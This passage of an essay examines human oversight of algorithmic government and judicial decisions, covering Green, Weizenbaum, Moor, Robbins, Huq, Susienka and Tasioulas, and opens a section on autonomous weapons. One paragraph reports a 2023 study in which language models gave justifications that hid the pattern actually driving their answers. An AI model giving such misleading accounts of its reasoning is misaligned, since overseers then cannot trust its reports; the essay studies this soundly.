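### Who benefits from an oversight rule?

An office that keeps a clerk to check the machine can still tell the public that a person makes every decision. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines that give people a part in decisions made with algorithms. Some restrict only decisions made without any human involvement, so a token signature satisfies them. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. The most demanding call for "meaningful"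 oversight, but none of them defines the term.

Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. London police officers who could reject a facial-recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to jail people the tool recommends releasing, and they do so more readily when the defendant is Black.

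Green also objects that the rule protects the system from criticism. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change a sentence. If the score may change one, the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough, and the judge's discretion let the court avoid that question.

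When such a system fails, the person who approved its output is the easiest to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial-recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had conceded that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and his department's leaders had chosen to use it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such employees a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame and protect the organisation and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. The clerk with 63 seconds per file is in the same position, because if a decision ruins a family, investigators will find her approval on it.

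Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to justify in writing why one suits the decision at all, provide evidence that the proposed human check works, and obtain public approval. He does not conclude that agencies should drop human review. The demand for evidence is the better part of his proposal. Public approval offers less protection than he hopes, since the Dutch parliamentary committee blamed the legislature, among others, for the childcare benefits affair.

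### When a check works

Defenders of human oversight can answer that most of this evidence comes from badly designed checks. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that effective oversight depends on whether the reviewer has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the machine's output. They do not test these conditions, and the support for them elsewhere is uneven.

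Bainbridge concluded from the research of her day that people are impressive problem solvers without time pressure but much less effective under it. The drop in the radiologists' accuracy over a morning suggests that a reviewer's workload also matters. An agency can't learn from either finding how many minutes a file needs, so it would have to measure that itself.

*Independent information* is the condition with the best support. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing its suggestion. He also cites a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of a risk tool's errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A machine's explanation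 is a poor substitute for separate evidence. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 one links them to larger gains over people working alone, but Green cites experiments in which they increased trust in wrong answers.

A reviewer without authority to overrule the machine controls nothing, but the London officers and the American judges had that authority and used it badly. It helped in the bird experiment, where people knew more than the machine. Formal authority can also take time to use, as with the clerk's ten-minute note. Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to a press release from the radiologists' society RSNA. That is reasonable for a radiologist who has time to look, but it is unfair to hold a clerk accountable without giving them that time.

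Bainbridge argued that people acquire working knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. The repeated COMPAS experiment, in which immediate feedback narrowed the algorithm's lead, supports her. She proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. An office could likewise give its clerks some files each week without a recommendation and tell them later how those cases turned out. Bainbridge warned against deliberately adding machine failures to keep people alert, because people would stop trusting the system, but a little distrust may be useful in a reviewer.

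Some agencies might do better to give the person a separate part of the work instead of a finished answer to approve. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments before mid-2023 that assigned people and machines different subtasks in advance, too few to show a clear gain. In their 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did significantly better than the others, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. A benefits office's software could compare the records, for example, and a clerk could ask the employer for the missing payslips, as Australian compliance officers did before Robodebt.

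## Are there decisions a machine should not make however well it performs?

Most of the usual reasons for keeping a decision with a person depend on how well the machine performs, so a better machine could remove them. A limit based on principle would apply even to a machine that outperformed every judge and doctor. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued for such a limit in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Others have since rejected it or tried to draw it elsewhere.

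### Calculation and judgement

At MIT in the 1960s, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words into its next question. If a user mentioned her mother, it might ask about her family. Nothing in the program represented what a mother is, yet many users confided in it. This shocked Weizenbaum, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008), his obituary in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Some psychiatrists hoped that such programs would one day treat patients.

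His book distinguishes deciding from choosing. As Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises it, deciding is computation, which programmers can in principle automate. Choosing takes judgement, which can include things that nobody can express in mathematics, such as emotions. In these terms a scan car decides but never chooses. Weizenbaum's case against automating choices runs roughly as follows:

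1. A computer calculates, which means that it applies rules to symbols.
2. Sentencing an offender or treating a troubled patient takes judgement, which people acquire by living among other people.
3. A computer has no such life, so its intelligence, however great, remains alien to human concerns.
4. Even when it reaches the right decision, it does so on a basis that nobody should accept.
5. In these matters, a decision is acceptable only if its basis is.
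6. People therefore ought not to give computers such tasks.

Weizenbaum doesn't state the fifth step, but his argument depends on it, because he concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes get them right. He thought it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer.

Weizenbaum also objected to people who calculate when they should judge. The University of St Andrews' summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* gives his example of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think it enough to oppose the bombing on moral grounds, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. By Weizenbaum's standard, keeping a person in charge is not sufficient, because the person may reason like a machine.

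The weak point in his argument concerns the basis of the decision. Suppose a judge sentences a burglar by tossing a coin and happens to give the right sentence. The burglar can still complain that the coin had nothing to do with what he did, and that it would probably have given the next defendant the wrong sentence. The second complaint doesn't apply to an accurate machine, and the first doesn't apply if the machine's sentences depend on the burglary rather than, say, the burglar's postcode. Whether the burglar's dignity gives him a claim to a human judge is a separate question. That leaves the third step, that a machine cannot weigh the facts properly because it has not lived a human life. This is harder to assess now than in 1976 because language models learn from an enormous written record of human concerns, though reading about grief is still different from experiencing it.

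Elsewhere in the book, Weizenbaum argues more cautiously that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knows how to make computers wise. That is sensible advice, but it would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer.

### Competence as a matter of evidence

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, answered Weizenbaum three years later in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979). He thought that only evidence could show how well a computer makes a given kind of decision, and that for most kinds nobody yet knew. He accused Weizenbaum of confusing a lack of information with a lack of competence. Just as a foreign doctor may understand a patient's illness better than anyone in the patient's village, a computer that never has an infection may still be good at treating them.

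The evidence that someone decides well depends on the kind of decision. Anyone can judge a bettor by how often his horses win, and if they usually do, it hardly matters whether he can explain his choices. Moor calls this deciding under clear standards. A professor's grading falls under fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many of the grades were correct, so a critic has to examine the reasons for individual grades. Weizenbaum's examples, sentencing and psychiatry, also fall under fuzzy standards.

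Moor thought a computer could pass such an examination. MYCIN, a 1970s program, used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections, and could show a physician how it had reached its advice. In an early evaluation, experts accepted 75 per cent of its recommendations. Moor could imagine a later computer justifying its criminal sentences with detailed precedents, or even with a superb theory of justice.

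Language models can now write such defences, but their reasons are weaker evidence than MYCIN's. MYCIN reported the rules it had used, whereas a language model writes an explanation much as it writes any other text. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always the first option. On new questions the models often picked the first option when it was wrong, and they justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Human judges' stated reasons can mislead too, but with a machine a tester can change one fact, such as the defendant's nationality, and run the case again to see whether the decision changes.

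Moor then rejects three rules. He argues that people should not keep every decision they want to make, because a computer might diagnose illness far better and save lives. Nor should they keep every decision they make better than a computer, since some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a small loss of quality. He also rejects the rule that people must always be able to override the computer. If computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever passengers intervened, there would be a strong moral argument against letting them intervene. Waymo already forbids its passengers to take the wheel.

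Moor makes one exception, which is that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, or which of them take priority. His examples include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. People judge all other decisions by these goals and have no further standard for judging the goals themselves. He expected the exception to restrict computers very little, because people rarely change their basic goals.

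### Can people set the goals and leave the means?

Moor's list of goals is so general that a judge who sentences to protect the public can accept it, and so can one who gives offenders what they deserve. If people reserve only the list for themselves, a machine may choose between those two aims. Moor says people should also reserve the priorities, but then the exception is no longer small, because sentencing and allocating school places both involve setting priorities.

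People could rank their aims in advance and let the machine apply the ranking. *AllotNet* (2026) describes such a system for distributing humanitarian aid. People set the weight of each consideration, the machine ranks the cases, and people review the resulting queue. Reviewers can read the weights to find out why one case comes before another. The developers validated the system on an artificial population.

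Setting the weights is hard. Suppose village A scores 9 out of 10 for need and 4 for the number of people a delivery would reach, while village B scores 6 and 8. If need counts for 60 per cent and reach for 40, A gets 7.0 points and B gets 6.8, so the truck goes to A. If each counts for half, A gets 6.5 and B gets 7.0, so it goes to B. Hardly anyone has a considered opinion on whether need deserves 50 or 60 per cent, and an official may not know what she thinks until she sees which village loses.

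People can therefore separate goals from means for one ranking, but not permanently. They refine their goals by seeing what those goals lead to in particular cases, and they stop seeing this when a machine handles every case. Moor's exception also needs to require that people regularly review the results and be able to change the weights.

*AllotNet* also specifies that the system may not reject anyone on its own. But a queue can reject people without anyone deciding to. If the system ranks 1,000 families and staff have time to review only the first 400, the other 600 get nothing because of their ranking. *AllotNet* itself does not treat human oversight as a guarantee.

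*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) allows a machine to carry out decisions that people have made in advance and to perform tasks that are not morally sensitive, such as moving about. The machine may not do anything on its own that influences the outcome of a moral decision. But a robot that picks its own route also determines whom it will meet, so if this condition covers indirect influence, the robot may not be free to move about either.

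### "Suspicious" and "loitering"

In *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), the philosopher Scott Robbins proposes that machines should not produce value judgements. He is most concerned about those that can lead to serious harm, such as detention. For example, a camera system could report that a man is alone and loitering, but it should not label him suspicious. A person should read the description and make that judgement.

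Robbins defends this line in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025). He argues that nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. A biopsy can show that software was wrong about a tumour, but if software flags a man as suspicious and the police stop him and find nothing, he may still have been behaving suspiciously. Robbins adds that machines lack the moral agency needed for evaluation, and that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot provide. He also fears that evaluations by machines could change people's values.

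Most useful labels, however, both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call these *thick concepts*, and "cruel" and "brave" are standard examples. "Suspicious" is one, and so is "loitering", which means standing about without a good reason. Saying that a man has stood by the entrance for twenty minutes is closer to pure description, but someone still had to decide that the length of time was worth reporting and the colour of his coat was not. The philosopher Adrian Yee, in *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis*, finds the definitions of "terrorist" used in current AI hard to justify, so the problem extends to the central category in the field Robbins studied.

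A distinction can be useful without being sharp. To test whether a label is an evaluation, one can ask whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about it. They could disagree about "suspicious" and "loitering", but hardly about the twenty minutes. By this test, software that filters abusive messages also makes evaluations, and few people would want to sort all their messages by hand. Robbins can allow the filter if he limits his ban to evaluations with grave consequences, but then the ban depends in large part on the stakes, not just on whether a decision is an evaluation.

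Limiting a machine to descriptions does not guarantee that a person decides, either. Robbins accepts, for example, software that listens to emergency calls and signals when it detects voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. He reasons that if the software misses a case, the call goes as it would have without it. This assumes the operator still listens just as carefully. There is reason to doubt that, because the breast-screening readers overlooked cancers their software had missed.

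Robbins also doubts that explanations could make a machine's evaluations acceptable. To check an explanation, a person must know which reasons would be good ones. He argues that people could then write those reasons into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. But people can often recognise a good reason that they could not have listed beforehand. A tax inspector, for example, may accept an excuse for a late return that she has never heard before.

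### Machines without values, people with less to decide

Robbins's point about moral agency is close to Müller's view that a machine has only the preferences people build into it. In his conversation with Hähnel, Müller considers this an essential difference between machines and living things. He is more tentative in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where he finds it tempting to say that current AI has preferences but no "real values", because it cannot reflect on its values or change them.

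A machine without values of its own may still serve other people's values very well, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without caring about the cold. The lack of values matters more when the standard built into the machine is wrong. Some of the Australian agency's own staff objected to Robodebt, but the software would have kept dividing annual incomes by 26 indefinitely. With machine learning, people may not even know what standard they have built in.

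The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) proposes judging the delegation of a task by whether it expands or diminishes human authorship. Authorship here means people's experience of themselves as the originators of events, which the Council regards as a basis for autonomy. The Council, which advises Germany's government and parliament, holds that no existing technology can substitute for human judgement, but it does not conclude that people must make every decision themselves. According to Euro Security's *We insist that people continue to have the last word* (2023), Council member Armin Grunwald thinks that even complete delegation can serve human autonomy. He adds that machines must not decide people's fates without expert human control.

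The Council's position is far from Weizenbaum's, as its discussion of psychotherapy shows. It notes that some apps have in effect replaced the therapist, the use of computers that alarmed Weizenbaum after ELIZA. It sees a benefit, because an app may reach people who would otherwise get therapy too late or not at all. It weighs this against poor quality control, threats to privacy, and the possibility that users become emotionally attached to the app.

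Applying the test takes a further judgement when one person's authorship grows and another's shrinks. Suppose software approves benefit claims within an hour instead of six weeks. The claimants can pay their rent and plan their lives, but the clerks lose most of their discretion. The claimants' gain clearly matters more here, but the Council offers no general way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. It does say to ask who gains and who loses, and that the people directly affected by a decision matter most.

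The Council weighs effects case by case, which puts it closer to Moor than to Weizenbaum. But because it counts authorship as a value, it can object even to a machine that makes no mistakes. A school that let software choose every pupil's subjects might get each choice right and still leave the pupils with no practice in choosing.

### If machines judge as well as people

Readers already rate ethical advice from machines about as highly as advice from people. Müller's encyclopedia entry cites a 2023 study by Terwiesch, Meincke and Nave that found no significant difference in how valuable people considered the two. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

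These ratings measure readers' opinions of the advice, which may reflect its tact and fluent prose. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that language models showed a stronger bias towards inaction in moral dilemmas than people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

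Suppose, though, that we knew machines judged ethical cases as well as people do. Robbins's point about measurement would then fail, because we could know this only if we had some way of assessing evaluations. Weizenbaum's third step would also become doubtful, since an intelligence alien to human concerns would be unlikely to judge ethical cases so well. He could still say that the basis of the decisions is unacceptable, but he would have to explain what is wrong with a basis that reliably produces sound judgements.

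The point about agency holds more narrowly, for decisions that count only if a particular person makes them. A machine may give a burglary victim good advice on whether to forgive the burglar, but it cannot forgive him on her behalf. A stranger cannot do so either, so this limit is not unique to machines. It also does not obviously apply to sentencing, where one qualified judge can replace another.

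Moor's exception for basic goals holds up best because it doesn't depend on how competent the machine is. If people have no further standard for judging their basic goals, a machine can be neither better nor worse than they are at choosing them. People keep the choice because the goals are theirs, but this doesn't settle how a whole society should choose its goals.

Better machines would make Robbins's worry about changing values more serious. In a 2023 experiment, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had produced advice for both sides on different occasions. The advice influenced people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much. Newspaper columnists also influence readers, but they disagree with one another, whereas one model can give millions of people the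 same advice. If those people come to share the priorities behind that advice, fewer of them will be able to tell when those priorities are mistaken.

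## Is a person owed a decision by another human being?

Suppose a machine sentences burglars at least as well as judges do. A burglar who gets the right sentence from it has no complaint about the result, but he may still object that no person judged him. His objection assumes a *right to a human decision*, which is a right to have a person and not a machine decide one's case. European data protection law contains a limited version of it. The moral claim reaches further, and defendants, asylum seekers and loan applicants could all make it. It combines four demands:

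- The decision-maker should be able to grasp what is at stake for the person, because human dignity requires it.
- The person should get reasons for the decision, and not just an account of what caused it.
- The decision-maker should treat the person as an individual and not as a member of a statistical group.
- Somebody should answer to the person for the decision.

A decision can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. A tired magistrate who hands out the usual sentence is accountable for it, but he may understand little of what it will do to the defendant.

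In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq points out that people design every decision machine and choose its training data. A right to some human involvement would therefore add nothing, because every automated decision already involves people. The right is meaningful only if it requires a person to judge the individual case once it arises.

### Bearing the weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that people lose something when AI decides grave matters about them, even if it always reaches the same conclusion as a human expert. She is concerned with relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and patient. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

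1. Everyone is entitled to *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as moral agents.
2. When a decision could cost someone their liberty or health, this respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. That means endorsing the decision for this person, knowing what it will do to their life.
3. Only an agent that is conscious of itself and shares human vulnerability can do this.
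4. AI systems are not such agents.
5. Their decisions therefore fail to show respect, even when they are correct.

An official who merely passes on the machine's result doesn't fill the gap, because she has not made the judgement her own. Susienka thinks that officials also lose an occasion to question the law. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence on the man in front of her has reason to ask whether the law is too harsh, and a society that hands such decisions to machines loses the habit of asking.

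The second step of the argument describes a good judge, but an American judge with a few minutes for each bail hearing may feel very little of the decision's weight. Susienka could reply that the defendant can at least blame the judge for not caring, whereas it makes no sense to blame a machine for that. This is fair, but it means that a human decision gives the defendant only a chance of being respected.

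Huq doubts that dignity favours human decisions, since a welfare applicant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who may dislike her. He mentions users of the therapy app Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Susienka would let people have an AI judge if they want one, for instance because courts have long treated people like them unfairly. Dignity therefore makes a better case for letting people choose a human judge than for banning machine judges.

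### Reasons and causes

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas asks whether machine judges could satisfy even a modest ideal of the rule of law, which requires laws to be clear, public and stable and officials to follow them. He thinks the ideal matters because it lets people take the law into account when deciding how to act. He argues that a judge should therefore reach a ruling because the law requires it, not just reach one that happens to match the law, and should be able to show this to the person concerned.

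Machine learning makes it difficult to get a useful explanation of a decision. A company may keep its program secret, or even the developers may not know why it produces a particular answer. Both problems are usually called *opacity*. Even when an explanation exists, it may be too technical for the person who needs it.

Even a clear explanation of a decision may not justify it. Tasioulas gives the example of Lex Machina, which predicts the outcomes of American patent cases using data from more than 100,000 earlier cases, including the names of the judges and law firms. If such a system decided cases, a company could learn exactly what caused it to lose and still have no reason to accept the decision.

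The hardest case is a machine that makes a decision and then supplies a good legal justification for it. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept that justification, since he proposes to evaluate AI judges by whether their written opinions persuade legal experts, however the machine reached the result. Tasioulas calls a justification that played no part in the decision "a fool's gold version" of a reason.

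An applicant who is given a false reason for a refusal can lose the chance to challenge the real one. In a hypothetical asylum case, a program refuses a woman's claim because few people from her region have succeeded before. A language model then writes that her account of her journey contains contradictions. Her lawyer uses her only appeal to prove that the account is consistent. But the refusal never depended on the supposed contradictions, so the program would refuse her again if it were rerun, and the language model might generate another justification.

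Rerunning a case with one fact changed comes closer to showing what actually caused the decision. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with 300 euros more income a month. If the bank has tested this on its system, the statement is true and useful to her, but she still doesn't know why the bank draws the line there.

People do not always report their own reasons reliably either. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. The participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained a choice they had not made. In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (2022), the legal scholar Christoph Winter argues that judges' written reasons may likewise be rationalisations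 that leave their true motives unknown. Huq adds that courts often give no reasons at all, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

Tasioulas argues that a human judge can at least make a decision for the reasons given. But so can some machines. A program that applies written rules, such as MYCIN, can report which rules it used. The demand for reasons is therefore an objection to opaque programs, and to judges who disguise their motives, but it doesn't by itself require that a person make the decision.

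The law does not require a full account of what caused a decision. *What's in the Box?* (2021), a chapter on European administrative law, discusses a Danish parent who asks for compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. If the authority refuses because the illness is not serious enough, it must name the illness and explain why it doesn't meet the statute's requirements. Nobody expects the authority to describe the caseworker's brain, and the chapter argues that describing an algorithm's inner workings would be equally irrelevant. It proposes an "administrative Turing test", which would allow machine-made decisions only where a person can't immediately tell them from human ones.

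That standard would give the parent something to contest. But *What's in the Box?* also notes that Danish law requires the explanation to be truthful, and a text can read like a caseworker's without being true. An authority would need to test both whether the letter sounds right and whether changing the stated grounds changes the decision.

### Evidence about other people

Susienka objects that a machine would judge her by her postcode, her parents' actions and what usually happens to people like her. She adds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. That claim is too strong, because a patient who hears that 90 per cent of people with her symptoms recover has learned something about her own prospects, though less than she might from a blood test.

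People generalise about individuals, as machines do. A loan officer who distrusts waiters because their income varies is using a statistic, and probably a bad one, since he compiled it from memory. A machine can take account of an applicant's own payslips. Huq concludes that there is no general difference between people and machines in this respect, but he looks for a narrower one in an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now because it usually is, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen were red, the friend would know, but the owner would still believe it was blue.

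Suppose 90 of the 100 people at a demonstration threw stones, and the police arrest one person at random. That person is 90 per cent likely to be guilty, but the evidence against them would be the same if they had stood by quietly. If courts convicted on such evidence, people at the demonstration would face the same risk of punishment whether or not they threw stones, so the threat of punishment would give them no reason not to.

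Huq accepts that individual treatment matters when a court establishes what somebody did, but not when it predicts what they will do, as in a bail hearing. Sentencing involves both. If a twenty-year-old burglar gets a longer sentence than his sixty-year-old accomplice because young men reoffend more often, he serves extra time for what other young men have done. He can object whether a machine or a judge set the sentence, so the demand for individual treatment limits the grounds for a decision more than who may make it.

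### Someone who answers

Tasioulas finds a clearer difference in the commitments a judge makes and a machine does not. The judge undertakes to follow the law, apply it faithfully, and stand behind her ruling as the one it requires. The defendant can hold her to these commitments because she could have decided otherwise. Tasioulas also values what he calls reciprocity, meaning that the same law guides citizens' actions and judges' rulings, and that each side in a trial has to deal with the other's arguments.

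Tasioulas draws on a passage in Plato's *Laws* about two sorts of doctor. One treats slaves by trial and error and explains nothing, while the other treats free citizens, discusses the illness with them and prescribes nothing without their consent. Tasioulas thinks a program trained on past cases resembles the slaves' doctor. The free citizens' doctor treats the patient as someone who can understand and decide, which has value whether or not the patient recovers.

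Tasioulas accepts that the people who built or bought the machine answer for it, but they answer to everyone for a system, not to one person for one ruling. A minister, for example, can defend a program that decides 100,000 asylum claims without having an opinion about any single claim.

The value of personal answerability is less clear. Tasioulas himself cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent, although cases were assigned at random. Every applicant had a judge who answered for the decision, but that did little to help a refugee assigned to the strict one. Tasioulas leaves open how to weigh answerability against consistency. Many asylum seekers would surely give up some answerability for more consistency.

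### A better machine instead of a human reviewer

The case that seems to best support a right to a human decision comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance, and an automated background check mistakenly failed her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq discusses her case at length but still rejects such a right.

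His main reason is that reviewers, like the clerk who skims 400 files a day, may add more mistakes than they correct. In an invented example, a machine refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly, and every applicant asks for a human review. The reviewers correct 40 of the 50 mistakes but wrongly overturn 57 of the 950 correct refusals, so the agency ends up with 67 wrong decisions instead of 50.

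Huq cites evidence that human discretion can make decisions less consistent and less accurate. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. In other studies, probation officers who overrode a risk score made the forecasts less accurate.

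Giving a review only to people who lose would not solve the problem. The people who appeal may be those with the most money or education rather than the best case. Some will lie, and a reviewer cannot easily tell them from people like Catherine Taylor. Each appeal that wrongly succeeds may also take a benefit from somebody who needs it.

Huq considers other grounds for the right and finds them too weak. A person may hope for mercy, but mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. People may fear that machines will give governments and companies too much power, but individuals invoking a right separately rarely correct such an imbalance. He would rather repair the system through better data and regular audits, which also help people who never complain, than rely on officials to correct individual records such as Taylor's.

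He therefore suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*, which people could enforce in court. The machine's confidence would have to match its accuracy, and its makers would also have to avoid relying on flawed training data and meet the usual standards of the industry. He leaves open exactly what privacy, equality and due process would require.

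The argument from errors is strong, but a simple count gives every error equal weight. In the example, the reviewers prevent 40 wrongful refusals but add 57 wrongful approvals. That is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful approval. The ratio is surely much higher for asylum claims, where a wrongful refusal may send someone back to torture, but it may not reach 1.4 for a small loan.

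Huq's preference for repairing the system also has a practical weakness, because auditors have to know that something is wrong. Australia's government abandoned Robodebt after individuals had challenged their debts in court. Huq allows that individual reviews may help to diagnose faults, but he gives this little weight. Improving the program a year later also would not have housed Taylor. She needed a way to submit evidence and have the record corrected quickly, which a good enough machine could also provide. Huq's argument is much weaker against this right to challenge a decision than against the right to have a human make it.

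Huq would still leave people the decisions that have too little data or an ethical component. He saw no prospect of machines handling ethical questions in the foreseeable future. In 2020 that was a reasonable view of programs that made predictions from past records. Language models now write ethical advice that readers rate as highly as a newspaper columnist's, so this technical limit is no longer a strong reason to leave ethical decisions to people. Anyone who wants judges to keep such decisions needs a moral argument, and Huq has rejected most of the existing ones.

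### What people prefer

Huq suspects that the wish for a human decision is little more than a taste, which the next generation may not share. In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge published an experiment in which students could sign up for a free assessment of their stress. Forty per cent signed up when a doctor was to make the assessment and 26 per cent when a computer was, although the researchers described both as equally accurate. In further experiments, they traced the reluctance to a belief that a machine would overlook what was special about the patient. The reluctance disappeared when they described the machine's care as tailored to the individual.

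Court cases show a similar pattern. Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with 1,822 participants, who trusted human judges more than algorithms even though they expected the algorithms to be faster and cheaper. They trusted the algorithms even less in emotionally complicated cases. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found that Americans considered human judges fairer, but that the gap shrank if the machine held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. A machine that did both seemed about as fair as a human judge who did neither. People considered human judges fairer more because they thought those judges were accurate and thorough than because they thought those judges understood the parties.

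People's opinions of automated decisions depend on how researchers ask about them. When Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) asked 958 Dutch adults to assess specific decisions, they often rated AI at least as highly as human experts, though many worried about automated decisions in general. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of Americans found it unacceptable to use computer-generated risk scores in parole decisions. About a quarter of this group said they objected because every person or situation is different.

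Most participants in these studies had nothing to lose in the cases they judged, and most of the research predates ChatGPT. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more errors. She gives no figures, but these offenders did have something to lose. Overall, the experiments suggest that much of what people want from a human judge is careful attention, which they would accept from a machine if they believed it could give it. The experiments do not settle what anyone is owed, because a polite machine may seem fair while applying an unlawful standard.

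### A machine on the bench

A criminal sentence sets a number of years and also blames the offender on behalf of the community. A machine can calculate that a burglary deserves four years, but it cannot blame anyone, so the demand that a person answer for the decision is stronger here than it is for a loan. A judge could read out the machine's sentence, but she would be blaming the burglar only if she had studied the case and could have chosen three years instead. Otherwise she would only be reporting a result.

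Machine judges are still rare. Winter reported that Estonia was testing software to decide small civil claims, but the Estonian justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing an AI judge. Since late 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body, has offered an AI arbitrator for certain construction disputes argued in writing. A human arbitrator reviews the award.

Winter sees real advantages in such systems. A program can show citizens how much crime they would prevent by jailing more defendants, a choice that remains hidden while each judge follows intuition. His main fear concerns the independence of the courts if machines come to do nearly all the judging:

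1. As machines replace judges, the courts lose democratic legitimacy.
2. The legislature uses this as a justification for writing more detailed rules, which leave the courts less discretion.
3. Voters start to blame the legislature for unpopular rulings, so even politicians who support independent courts come under pressure to tighten control.
4. Power moves from the courts to the legislature, and the courts can no longer restrain it.

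Winter presents this as a risk, not a certainty. The chain breaks at the first step if people come to trust machine judges more than human ones. A more direct danger, which does not depend on public trust, is that whoever controls the software can change every ruling with a single update. A government that wants different rulings from human judges has to replace or intimidate them one by one, and some will resist in public. Because the state is the burglar's opponent in court, he has a reason to want a human judge even if the machine could explain itself perfectly.

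### The parking fine again

Few drivers need anyone to bear the moral weight of a parking fine, and Susienka limits her argument to grave matters. The reasons for a fine are also easy to give, at least if simple software looks up the plate. If the car had no right to be parked at five past two, that fact both caused the fine and justifies it. The council is answerable for the scheme as a whole, which seems enough for a sum this small.

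The case for individual attention is harder to judge. Huq argues that where the law is a fixed rule, a new fact rarely matters, because the rule already lists everything relevant. He is right about a driver fined for parking who explains that her meeting ran late. But a driver who was unloading a sofa is asking the council to apply its existing rule, which exempts unloading, to a fact the machine didn't have. She needs a quick way to send in the delivery note and get the fine cancelled. It hardly matters whether a person or a program reads the note, as long as they read it correctly.

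The stakes can also grow. A disabled driver whose permit is not linked to her number plate may get a wrongful fine every week. If she can't pay and the software keeps rejecting her objections, the fines may turn into a debt, and a bailiff may come to collect it. By then she has a much stronger claim to speak to a person than she had over the first fine.

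## Who is responsible when a machine selects a target?

The demand for accountability is strongest when a decision kills someone. Nobody can undo a killing, so much of what survivors can still ask for is that someone take responsibility for it.

Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in relation to autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that a person activates such a weapon, which then selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. The person may not know what it will hit, when or where. A drone whose pilot chooses the target is not autonomous in this sense, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

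### Three candidates and no culprit

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* in a 2004 article of that name. He started from a common view that people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour, and an operator who ignores the manual becomes responsible instead. But a machine that keeps learning after delivery changes its own rules, so neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that blaming either would be unfair. He didn't think society would give up such machines, so he expected it to face harms for which nobody is responsible.

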